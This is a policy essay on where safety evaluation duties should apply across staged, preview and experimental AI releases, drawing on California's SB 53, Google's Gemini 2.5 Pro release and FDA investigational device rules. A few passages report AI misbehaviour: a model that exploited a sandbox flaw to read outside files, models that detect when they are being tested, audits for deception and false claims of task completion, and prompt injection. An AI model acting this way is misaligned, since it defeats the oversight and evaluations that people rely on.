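# Where evaluation gates should attach in staged and experimental AI model releases

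## Release stages and the duties an evaluation gate triggers

An evaluation gate is a point that an AI model may not pass until its developer has run specified safety evaluations and acted on the results. Most of the laws, voluntary commitments and company policies that create such gates attach them to "deployment", but deployment is rarely one event. A new model usually reaches the developer's own staff first, then some outside testers, then chosen customers, then a large public under a label like "preview", and finally everyone, a process that can take months. Definitions differ on which step counts as deployment. Under a definition that covers only the finished product, a model could have millions of users before anyone has a duty to evaluate it.

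The rules mostly concern frontier models, roughly the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Legislators need a measurable definition, so the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a transparency law for AI developers, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, including later fine-tuning. Training produces a very large set of numbers, the weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Developers save copies of the weights during training, and each saved copy is a checkpoint. The distinction between a model and a checkpoint matters because testers always test a particular checkpoint, and customers may end up using a different one.

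### What a safety evaluation tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives a fair picture of current practice. (A system card, or model card, is the document in which a developer reports a model's properties and safety evaluations.) Anthropic reports results in seven areas, and most of the safety work in them comes down to four questions:

- Can the model do something dangerous? Anthropic judged that this one could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts whom a new weapon would require. Other tests measured skill at finding and exploiting software flaws.
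- Does it refuse when it should? Testers send harmful requests, both singly and over long conversations, and also send harmless requests on sensitive subjects to check that the model doesn't refuse those.
- Can an outsider hijack it? A model that browses the web or runs code may read text in which an attacker has hidden instructions (this is "prompt injection").
- Does it misbehave without anyone asking it to? An automated audit looks for deception, for disregard of explicit limits and for false claims to have finished a task.

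The card also covers model welfare (whether the model has interests that deserve protection) and general capabilities such as coding.

An evaluation can be inconclusive. On a test of running online influence campaigns, a variant of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its risk thresholds. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to separate strong models and used simulated people as its targets. Good behaviour in a test is also weaker evidence when a model can detect that it is being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its November 2026 model GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than its predecessor.

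The configuration tested also matters. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has extra safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted users. Anthropic also keeps a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards at all. Testers should turn the safeguards off to find the worst the model could do, and run a separate test with them on to find what an ordinary customer will meet. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, though outside groups contributed some. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the card for the next version, which includes a report by METR, an independent evaluation organisation.

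### Four duties that a gate can impose

The event that brings a gate into play is its trigger. What the trigger sets off can be any of four duties, or several together:

1. to evaluate the model;
2. to apply safeguards that match what the evaluation found;
3. to publish the results;
4. to notify a public authority, or give it access to the model.

Passing an evaluation gate involves several separate acts. A developer can do one and omit another, and existing rules allow this.

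California law can require a developer to publish without requiring it to evaluate. Every developer of a frontier model must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys the model. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million or less, the report needs seven items, none of which is a safety finding: a website, a way to make contact, the release date, the languages, the kinds of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Only developers with higher revenue must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law also requires these larger developers to notify the state without publishing. They must send a state office regular summaries of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from using their models internally, by default every three months, and the statute exempts those summaries from public-records requests.

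Company policies are supposed to link evaluations to safeguards. Most leading developers have published a "frontier safety framework", a policy on how they will handle catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the core of a good framework as an if-then rule: if a measure of risk reaches a set level, safeguards must reach a corresponding level, and if they can't, the company stops developing or deploying until they can. OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.2 Astra broadly follows this pattern. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI determined that the model met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" thresholds for biology and chemistry and for AI self-improvement, and reported applying its strongest safeguards yet.

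But the "then" is often soft. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from older high-risk industries, and the median score was 18%. Most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps such as pausing development. A company with wording like that could run every test, find a threshold crossed, release anyway and arguably still be within its own policy. (The scores measure written commitments. Actual practice may be better, or worse.)

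When an evaluation gate applies also depends on the duty, because duties can have different triggers. In California, the transparency report is due at deployment, while the summaries to the state office cover internal use and are due on scheduled dates.

### Where staged release came from

The best-known early case of staged release is GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI first released only the smallest of its four sizes, with 124 million parameters (individual weights), because it feared that people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. The 355-million-parameter version followed in May, the 774-million version in August, and the full 1.5-billion version in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the gaps gave OpenAI time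 to analyse risks and use findings from a smaller model to decide whether to release a larger one. Meanwhile, four research institutions studied misuse, bias and the detection of machine-written text. OpenAI found little evidence of misuse, but its monitoring relied on public discussion and could easily have missed a capable state or criminal group.

Each stage of GPT-2's release was a different model, and no stage could be undone because anyone could download the model. Commercial developers today more often keep a single model's weights on their own servers and give access to a growing number of people.

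*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access: fully closed; gradual or staged; hosted, where people use the model through the developer's website or app; API, which lets other companies' software call the model; downloadable; and fully open, which includes training data and other components. More openness makes outside research and auditing easier but makes risks harder to control. Solaiman placed each system by its original method of release, so each has one position, but a model in 2026 tends to pass through several levels.

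### The usual stages in order

Not every release includes every stage, and some overlap.

A release begins with a checkpoint that the developer considers finished or nearly finished. Only the people training and testing the model have access, and they can reverse nearly everything by deleting the checkpoint, returning to an earlier one, or training further. This stage still carries some risk because training can involve letting the model take actions in software environments. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the company's latest models while it strengthened and attacked its own research environments. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer.

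The next stage is internal use, when staff use the model in their own work. Access may extend to the whole company and to any internal software that calls the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, before release, the model helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that were otherwise infeasible. The developer can switch the model off quickly, but code that the model has written may already be running elsewhere. Internal use can also reveal problems that formal testing missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model for long-running tasks produced new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations and monitoring, and then partly restored access. Outsiders usually learn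 about such problems late, if at all. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) observes that companies often deploy their most advanced systems internally first, and that far less is known about these decisions than about external releases. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on internal deployment, but the public could read it only when the card came out.

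Outside red-teamers usually come next. They deliberately attack the model to find its failures before someone hostile does. They are a small, chosen group and may get versions that the public never will. Anthropic, for example, gives its external evaluators versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. The developer can end their access at any time. Incidents can also happen during this testing. One of Anthropic's partners saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity.

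Some developers also enter an unreleased model anonymously on a public comparison site, where visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to rank models. Anyone who visits can use the unreleased model without choosing it or knowing whose it is. The developer can withdraw the model at any time, but visitors keep the answers they received.

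Selected partners are typically companies or research groups that have applied for access or that the developer has invited. This stage may last days or never end. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a release to a limited set of organisations on the first day, and to paying ChatGPT users and the API within days. Anthropic, by contrast, reserves direct access to Mythos 5.1 for vetted users and sells Fable 5.1 to everyone else. Partners may also do some testing. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that customers with early access to Fable 5 ran their own tests. A developer that hosts the model can revoke a partner's access but, as Solaiman points out, can't fully monitor whether people share their screens or passwords.

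An experimental or preview release gives outsiders access to a model labeled as unfinished or on trial. It can be open to everyone and reach millions of people. The developer can still withdraw the model, probably with less embarrassment than later, because the label gave users some warning. General availability is the developer's declaration that the model is a finished product, open to all customers. The model itself doesn't have to change. Withdrawing it is still technically simple while the developer hosts it, but by then other businesses may have built products on it.

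Later updates reach people who are already using the model. Anthropic published the card for version 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and announced version 5.2 about ten weeks later, on 9 November. An update may leave the weights unchanged. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its own website, safety instructions in the system prompt (the standing text that precedes every conversation) improved the model's handling of harmful requests, so editing that text could also change the model's behaviour. A developer can undo an update if it has kept the previous version. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that risk assessment "may take place throughout" a model's life, including during development and after deployment, which permits an evaluation at any of these stages but does not specify one.

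This reversibility depends on the developer keeping the weights private. Nobody can recall published weights. People who have downloaded them can copy them, run them on their own machines and pass them on, and Solaiman notes that they can also more easily weaken or disable safeguards such as content filters. A leak has the same effect. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, planning to release the weights afterwards, but they leaked twelve days later. For a model with open weights, the last gate at which the developer can still withhold the model is the one before it publishes the weights, whatever it calls that stage.

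### An invented release, and six possible triggers

The release below is invented. Its numbers are round, and it includes all the stages, so that different rules can meet the same facts.

| Day | Event | Who has access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer saves the final checkpoint | The team that trained it |
| 5 | Internal use begins | 2,000 staff |
| 20–40 | Outside red-teaming | 50 red-teamers |
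| 30–40 | Anonymous testing on a public comparison site | 10,000 users a day |
| 40 | Limited-access release | 20,000 users at partner firms |
| 60 | "Experimental" release | 5 million users |
| 100 | General availability | All customers |
| 130 | Update | All customers |

Rule-makers could attach the duties to any of six kinds of event:

- *The developer's label.* The duties begin when the developer declares the model generally available.
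- *Outside access.* They begin when someone outside the company can first use the model.
- *Market placement.* They begin when the developer first makes the model available on a particular market, which is the trigger in the European Union's AI Act.
- *Internal use.* They begin when the developer's staff or systems start using the model for work other than testing it.
- *Capability.* They begin when the model reaches a set level of some dangerous ability, at whatever stage that happens.
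- *Change.* They begin again when the developer alters a released model by more than a set amount.

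## Experimental releases of AI models and of medical devices

If a gate's duties begin only when a developer declares its model finished, the developer can delay them by calling the model something else. Google came close to doing this in spring 2025, when it released what it described as its most intelligent model to the public, called the release "experimental", and published no model card for 22 days. US law also has an experimental category, for medical devices, but it is much more restrictive. A company that uses it must accept limits on whom it supplies, what it advertises and how much it charges.

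### Gemini 2.5 Pro, March to June 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental on 25 March 2025. In the announcement, *Gemini 2.5*, Koray Kavukcuoglu (2025), chief technology officer of Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, reported that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Google gave immediate access to developers through Google AI Studio, a website for trying out and building on its models, and to paying subscribers through the Gemini app. Four days later it opened the model to every user of the app, with tighter limits for those who didn't pay. Android Central's *Google is gifting its best AI model yet* (2025) quotes the company's explanation: "we want to get our most intelligent model into more people's hands asap".

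Neither step came with a model card. According to TIME, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch on 3 April that this was an experimental release and that Google had already run safety tests. Doshi added that Google wanted to release the model in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it, and would publish a card at the production launch. By 3 April, all free users of the app, hundreds of millions of people by TIME's figure, could already use the model.

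The next day Google began selling access. Until then developers could send the model 25 requests a day. Paying customers could now send up to 2,000 a minute with no daily maximum, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google makes its reasoning-optimized Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in public preview* (2025). Google called the paid version a "public preview" and kept the free experimental version running beside it, according to its *Start building with Gemini 2.5 Pro*. Both versions were the same model. Google wrote in a footnote to the 9 May edition of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that the model previously called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" would now be called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)".

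Google published the first edition of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April. It had only a brief section on safety tests and deferred the detailed technical report until the 2.5 series was generally available. On 28 April, 34 days after the model's release, Google replaced this edition with a 17-page version that included results from specific evaluations.

Google DeepMind's safety framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm without added safeguards, and sets alert thresholds well below them. In the May edition, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached none of the critical levels but had reached an alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its work on safeguards.

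Google released new preview versions in May and June, and on 17 June, 84 days after the first release, it made the June version generally available. Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick (2025) told developers in *Gemini 2.5* that the generally available version had "no changes from the 06-05 preview". The label therefore changed from experimental to preview, and later from preview to generally available, without any change to the model either time. A rule based on those labels would have treated identical weights differently.

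### What Google had promised

Google had made two relevant sets of voluntary promises. The first was in July 2023, when Google and other companies promised in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope", and to include "the safety evaluations conducted". The promises covered models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly qualified, given how Google advertised it.

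The second set came out of the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, lists Google among 16 signatories. They promised to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle, including before deploying that model or system". They also promised "public transparency" about how they carried this out, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial secrets. Finally, they promised to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing risks. The text defines "frontier AI" but not "deploying".

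On 9 April, before any card existed, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that Google appeared to have broken both sets of promises, and that it had not answered when the reporters asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model. After the first card appeared, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called it "meager". In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025), he suggests that the card may have been delayed because Google either "hadn't finished its safety testing" or had finished but had a new policy of withholding the results until the model reached all its users. A Google spokesperson told the reporters that any suggestion of a broken commitment was "inaccurate".

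In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter to the head of Google DeepMind organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK, and the number has since grown to 63. *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) rejects the experimental label as an excuse. It asks Google for a timetable for future safety reports, the names of outside testers and the dates of their work, and a definition of deployment under which "when a model is publicly accessible, it is deployed".

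Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the company as saying that its models went through "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers" (UK AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute). Google told TIME that the other testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also disclosed that the institute had received the model only after the release on 25 March.

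An institute that received the model in, say, April was testing it before deployment if 17 June counts as the date Google deployed it, but started too late to influence the decision to deploy if 25 March does.

Whether Google broke its word depends on which promise one reads. The White House text covers public releases, so labelling a release experimental does not exempt it. But the text sets no deadline for the report, so a company that publishes three weeks or three months late can still claim to have published. The Seoul text requires assessment before deployment but also leaves the publication date open. Google's silence about government testing is harder to defend, because Google had separately promised to explain the role of outsiders and reporters had asked directly. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* makes roughly the same distinction. It accuses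 Google of violating only the "spirit" of the promise to assess risks before deployment, but of "explicitly" violating the promise on outside involvement.

A company can also avoid such a promise by arguing that it does not cover a particular model. Kahn and Nolan also reported that in April 2025 OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for its new model GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". A better definition of deployment would not address that argument.

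### Gemini 2.0 Pro and the previews of 2026

Gemini 2.5 Pro eventually left the experimental stage, but its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Pro, never did. Google released an experimental version of 2.0 Pro to developers and paying users of the Gemini app in February 2025, describing it as better at coding and complex prompts than any model it had released before (Google, 2025). In April, Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, noted that Google was retiring the 2.0 Pro preview entirely in favour of 2.5.

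Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists cards for the smaller models Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite but none for 2.0 Pro. According to a footnote, this is because Google released 2.0 Pro "as an experimental model only". Google later published some of its dangerous-capability results for 2.0 Pro as a comparison in the 2.5 Pro card. But a promise to publish a card at the production launch creates no obligation if that launch never happens, as was the case with 2.0 Pro.

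Google's practice has since improved. In November 2025 it published a separate safety document for Gemini 3 Pro, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (Google, 2025). Gemini 3.1 Pro followed on 19 February 2026, the date of Willison's post *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), and Google DeepMind's list gives the same date for its model card. The model had a card although it was a preview. Google's developer page, *Gemini 3.1 Pro preview* (2026), links to the card and offers the model only in versions with "preview" in their names.

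The pace of release hasn't stopped Google from publishing cards, either. Shao (2026), in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, counted four releases in the Flash line between May and September 2026, and each has a card. The list shows only when Google last updated a card, so it can't prove that every card came out on release day. California's transparency law, in force since January 2026, may partly explain the change, although the card for Gemini 3 Pro is older than that. Either way, Google can evidently write a card for a preview in time for its release.

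### The argument that an experimental release is not deployment

Doshi's explanation in April 2025 deserves a closer look, because any developer could use it. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. The model is unfinished.
2. The label warns users that it is.
3. The purpose of the release is to collect feedback, so it belongs to development.
4. The developer has already tested the model internally.

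The conclusion is that duties tied to deployment, such as publishing a card, can wait for the production launch.

The claim that the model was unfinished is partly true, since Google kept working on it. The May version scored 75.6% on LiveCodeBench, a test of writing code, up from 70.4% for the March version. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, the score fell from 86.7% to 83.0%. One would expect changes like these from any update, including an update to a finished product. Google also relied on its evaluations of the March version to conclude that the May version was unlikely to reach most of its critical capability levels, and it repeated only some of the cybersecurity tests. If the March results could cover a later version, the March model was finished enough for Google to publish them. If a model is unfinished, that also seems like a reason to be more careful about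 releasing it to the public.

Google does warn users about preview models, but its notice is mostly about reliability. According to TechInformed's summary of the notice that applied to Gemini 3.1 Pro, preview models may change before they become stable and may have stricter usage limits. This helps a programmer decide whether to build on the model, but it doesn't help someone whose employer is attacked by a hacker using it, because that person never saw the notice. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford and one of the letter's signatories, compared releasing models this way to a carmaker asking the public for feedback when the brakes fail. In that comparison, the people at risk include pedestrians, who wouldn't have seen a warning placed in the car.

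Google does seem to use feedback from its experimental releases. It presented Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental as a response to developers' feedback on an earlier experimental model. But collecting feedback doesn't require a release on this scale. In May 2025, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was still a preview, Google held back an enhanced reasoning mode called Deep Think and gave access to trusted testers first. Google's *Gemini 2.5* update that month said the company was "taking extra time to conduct more frontier safety evaluations". The paid preview is the hardest release to explain as a way to collect feedback. Willison noted that Google used data from its free tier, but not its paid tier, to improve its products, so the heaviest users were contributing the least. By the time of general availability, *We're expanding our Gemini 2.5 family of models* (Doshi, 2025) could name companies, including Snap,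 that had been using the latest versions "in-production for the last few weeks".

Google probably did run the internal tests it claimed, but it didn't mention dangerous-capability tests. Its spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" had taken place before release. In the card, Google describes both as checks on behaviour, such as whether the model breaks content rules, and lists its dangerous-capability tests separately. Those tests may also have been complete by 25 March, but Google hasn't published a date. It has published that its evaluations of the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, gave it confidence that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level.

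Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, objected at the time that without a card, outsiders could not tell whether Google had done any safety evaluations. Google could have published the results with little extra work if the tests were complete, and the premise is false if they weren't.

Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. The premises describe the developer's intentions and its view of the product, while the risk depends on what the model can do and who can use it. The argument has some force for small trials, because a developer that had to write a full report for each of a dozen short-lived versions might run fewer trials or write reports with very little detail. That would be a reason for a lighter reporting requirement below some number of users, but Gemini 2.5 Pro would have passed any plausible number within a week.

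### Bing in India and the anonymous chatbots

A developer can also test a model on the public without any label. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India, months before OpenAI announced the model. The two companies' joint Deployment Safety Board was supposed to approve such releases first, but it hadn't approved this one.

The evidence for this came out slowly. In November 2022 someone complained on Microsoft's support forum about a rude Bing chatbot called Sydney, though the complaint doesn't establish which model was behind it. In June 2024 Kevin Roose's *New York Times* article *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* reported the account of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who had heard that Microsoft ran the test without the board's approval and that the board did nothing to stop a wider rollout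 once it found out. A Microsoft spokesman first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. After publication, the company confirmed that small tests had mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

Keach Hagey's 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article, *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI*, reports that the independent members of OpenAI's board learned of the missed approval from an employee in a hallway, after a six-hour meeting at which nobody had mentioned it.

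Microsoft's admission establishes the main facts but doesn't explain why the approval was missing. Microsoft may have thought that a small test was not a deployment, or somebody may have failed to ask. Outsiders can't tell which, because the companies haven't published the board's rules. The case shows that a joint board with the power to approve releases is of little use if nobody tells it that one is happening.

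Anonymous testing on comparison sites is more open, in that the practice is widely known. In April 2024 a strong model called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared without explanation on Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena), the best-known of these sites. Two more models with similar names followed. On 13 May, the day OpenAI launched GPT-4o, one of its researchers confirmed that one of these models had been a version of GPT-4o. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site in the run-up to releasing its Llama 4 models.

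Gemini 2.5 Pro went through the same stage. Kavukcuoglu announced that it "debuts at #1 on LMArena", but a model can't be ranked on its first day unless people have already voted on it. The site confirmed that it had tested the model under the code name "nebula". Members of the public were therefore using Gemini 2.5 Pro before 25 March, so even applying the parliamentarians' definition requires deciding whether this counts as public access.

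There is a reasonable case that anonymous model testing on Chatbot Arena shouldn't require an evaluation gate. Its purpose is measurement, and California's law exempts some access given for evaluation. Visitors also can't choose the model, which would make a long attack difficult to carry out. On the other hand, their votes provide little evidence about safety. Chatbot Arena did warn visitors that it was a "research preview" with limited safety measures, but it could hardly warn them about a particular model while hiding that model's identity.

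### How US law handles experimental devices

A US manufacturer generally needs clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a new medical device that carries much risk. For some devices, the FDA wants evidence from patients, which the manufacturer can't get until patients use the device. The investigational device exemption, in Part 812 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, lets the manufacturer supply the device for a study of its safety or effectiveness if it meets certain conditions.

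The conditions are stricter for riskier devices. A "significant risk" device is one that could pose a serious risk to the health, safety or welfare of the people in the study, as many implants and life-supporting devices do. The sponsor of such a study must send the FDA an application containing a plan and a report of all earlier laboratory, animal and human testing. The study may begin only when the FDA approves the application or 30 days pass without an objection. A study of a less risky device doesn't need this application.

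In both cases, an institutional review board, a committee that judges the ethics of research on people, must approve the study. Participants must give informed consent, with narrow exceptions. The sponsor must also monitor the study. If an unexpected harm turns out to pose an unreasonable risk, the sponsor has only days to stop the parts of the study that present that risk.

Section 812.7 is aimed at companies that might run a business and call it a study. The sponsor may not:

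- promote or test-market the device before approval;
- charge more than it needs to recover the costs of manufacture, research, development and handling;
- unduly prolong the study, and it must stop promptly if the data show that approval can't be justified;
- represent the device as safe or effective for the purpose under study.

A second set of rules, for in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples such as blood or tissue), deals with labels more directly. A product still in the laboratory research phase can avoid most device requirements if it is labeled "For Research Use Only. Not for use in diagnostic procedures." This label appealed to manufacturers that sold to hospital laboratories, because a laboratory could use the product to diagnose patients anyway.

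The FDA responded with the guidance document *Distribution of In Vitro Diagnostic Products Labeled for Research Use Only or Investigational Use Only* (2013). It explains that the agency determines what a product is for by looking at all the circumstances of its distribution, not just the label. If a company advertises the product for diagnosis, or helps clinical laboratories validate it for that purpose, the FDA may conclude that the label is false and that the company is selling an unapproved device.

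The guidance isn't binding, and the final version is milder than the 2011 draft, in which the FDA wanted manufacturers to stop selling to laboratories they knew were using research products on patients. Knowing about the misuse is weaker evidence than encouraging it.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro under the device rules

Suppose these rules had applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro from 25 March to 17 June 2025, counting the paid preview as part of the same trial because it began with the same model.

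| Condition | What happened | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's permission, if the risk is significant | Google needed no permission and sought none publicly | Depends on the risk class |
| Independent ethics review | An internal Google DeepMind council made the release decisions | No |
| Informed consent | Users saw "Experimental" in the model's name | No |
| No promotion | Google advertised the model from day 0 | No |
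| No charge above cost | Subscribers had access from day 0, and Google sold access to developers from day 10 | Unknown |
| No undue prolonging | The trial lasted 84 days, with no end date announced at the start | Unclear |
| No claim that it is effective | Google claimed leading results in reasoning and coding | No |
| Distribution matches the label | All app users had access from day 4, and companies later used preview versions in production | No |

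The risk class is the hardest to settle. Under device law, it depends on the risk to the people in the study, and for most people a session with a chatbot is not dangerous. On that reading, Google could have skipped the application to the regulator, though it would still have needed ethics board approval, consent and compliance with section 812.7. If the class also depended on risks to everyone else, the cyber alert threshold would have supported the stricter class. It would also have supported finishing the relevant tests before the trial, since a sponsor must submit its earlier results with the application.

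Google did have a process for ethics review. The May edition of the card describes an internal Responsibility and Safety Council that reviewed assessments of the model and made the release decisions. A device review board, by contrast, must include at least one member with no other tie to the institution, and members can't vote on projects in which they have a conflicting interest.

Google might have satisfied the rule on price easily. Device sponsors may recover research and development costs, which are very high for a frontier model, so Google could have sold a great deal of access before it made a profit on that basis. Outsiders can't check this because Google doesn't publish the figures. A cost rule of this kind would put little pressure on an AI developer, much less than the ban on promotion would.

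Google's 84-day trial was not long by the standards of a clinical study, but Google did not say what question the trial was meant to answer, so it had no clear end. Gemini 2.0 Pro is a better example of this, as its trial ended because Google had a newer model.

The research-use guidance fits the case most closely. On the first day, Kavukcuoglu promised pricing that would allow "scaled production use". By June, Google was naming business customers that had preview versions in production. If a diagnostics company labeled a test "research use only" but sold it to hospitals and named them in a press release, it would struggle to persuade the FDA that the label was accurate.

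### Where the analogy fails

Experimental releases of medical devices and AI models differ most in who gets hurt. The rules on investigational devices mainly protect the patient who agrees to try one, so they rely heavily on consent. The most serious risks from a frontier model fall on people who never use it, and its users can't consent for them. A perfect consent form would have done almost nothing about the cyber risk that Google found. The device rules more relevant to these risks are those that control who gets the device and require earlier test results before the study begins.

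A medical device has an intended use, so the FDA can check whether a glucose meter measures glucose and whether its manufacturer advertises it for anything else. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, many of them unknown to its developer. This makes "safe and effective" hard to define and a research-only label hard to enforce, since a student, a programmer and a hospital may all use the same service.

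A manufacturer accepts the conditions of an investigational exemption because it otherwise couldn't supply the device at all, and because the study can lead to approval. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, no US regulator had to approve a language model before it went on sale. By Google's own account, the experimental label only let it publish a voluntary report later. A developer in that position has little reason to accept strict conditions on a trial unless a full release comes with stricter ones.

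Finally, companies can release and withdraw software faster than medical devices. A 30-day wait is minor for a device that takes years to develop, but the four Flash models of 2026 came out three to nine weeks apart. Google can withdraw a hosted model from everyone within hours, while surgeons would have to remove an implant from each patient. This supports lighter rules for trials of hosted models, though withdrawal can't undo an attack that has already happened.

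Some of the device conditions would still transfer easily to AI models. A rule could let a developer call a release experimental only if the developer caps the number of users, sets an end date, keeps the model out of production use, and gives an authority the results of its dangerous-capability evaluations before the trial begins. Google's handling of Deep Think in May 2025 might have come close to qualifying. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have lost the exemption by 29 March 2025, when Google opened it to everyone with the app.

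## Legal definitions of deployment in California, New York and the European Union

Neither California's frontier AI law nor the European Union's AI Act has a separate category for experimental releases of general-purpose models, and calling a release "experimental" has no legal effect by itself. Under both laws, the main duties begin when outsiders get access to the model. California exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, whereas the EU exception depends mainly on whether the developer supplied the model in the course of business. New York has copied California's definition of deployment word for word, and Illinois has copied it with one addition.

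### California's definition, phrase by phrase

SB 53 defines "deploy" in section 22757.11 of California's Business and Professions Code. A developer deploys a frontier model when it makes the model "available to a third party", who can then use, change or copy it, or build it into other software. The only exclusion is for access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". AGORA's copy of the statute does not define "available", "third party" or "primary purpose", so a court would have to rely on their ordinary meaning and the rest of the text.

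"Make available" is a broad term that covers giving even one customer access to a model, whatever the price and whether or not the model is finished. Offering access is probably enough, even if nobody has logged in yet. But the developer has to be the one who gives the access, so stealing the weights doesn't count as deployment.

A "third party" is presumably anyone outside the developer, so purely internal use by its own staff would not count as deployment. Outside testers are third parties, because another provision of the statute refers to developers "using third parties to assess" catastrophic risks. Giving them access would therefore count as deployment without the exclusion. The exclusion no longer applies if a red-teamer keeps an account after the testing ends and uses it for ordinary work.

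The words "for use, modification, copying" cover a chatbot, an API and downloadable weights. They apply less clearly when the developer runs the model and hands over only the results. For example, a developer might use an unreleased model to search a bank's software for flaws and send the bank a report. The bank hasn't used the model, so on an ordinary reading the developer hasn't deployed it, even though the bank is paying for the model's work. This gap will probably matter more as models do longer jobs with less supervision.

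The exclusion is the hardest part to apply. Grammatically, the purpose belongs to the act of making the model available, so the developer's purpose counts. The developer knows that purpose best, but what users do with the model is still good evidence of it. "Primary" allows for secondary purposes. One way to rank the purposes is to ask whether the developer would have given the same access if it had expected to learn nothing from it. If so, evaluation was not the primary purpose.

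"Evaluating" can also mean trying a product before buying it, as prospective customers often do when software companies give them a free trial. Read literally, the exclusion could cover a 30-day trial for every large company in America. The better reading is that it doesn't, because a developer offers such a trial to sell the model, but the statute doesn't state this.

### Four kinds of access under the California test

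Red-teamers are the easy case, paid or unpaid, because the developer gives them access to the model so that they can find its failures.

A free beta that collects feedback is much harder to classify, because the developer can adapt Google's argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro to the statute and say that the access is for "developing" the model. That argument is convincing for a closed beta with a few hundred testers who fill in questionnaires, but not for an open beta with five million users, because no developer needs that many people to find a model's faults, and nearly all of them are using it for their own work. Section 5 of the bill also requires courts to construe the act liberally "to effectuate its purposes". Those purposes include timely information for the public, which favours reading the exclusion narrowly.

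A court could decide such a case on the developer's own announcements. Google said it widened access to Gemini 2.5 Pro to get the model into more people's hands. That describes distribution, and a lawyer for the state would quote it. If SB 53 had been in force and the model was above the compute threshold, Google would probably have owed a report on 25 March 2025 rather than 22 days later.

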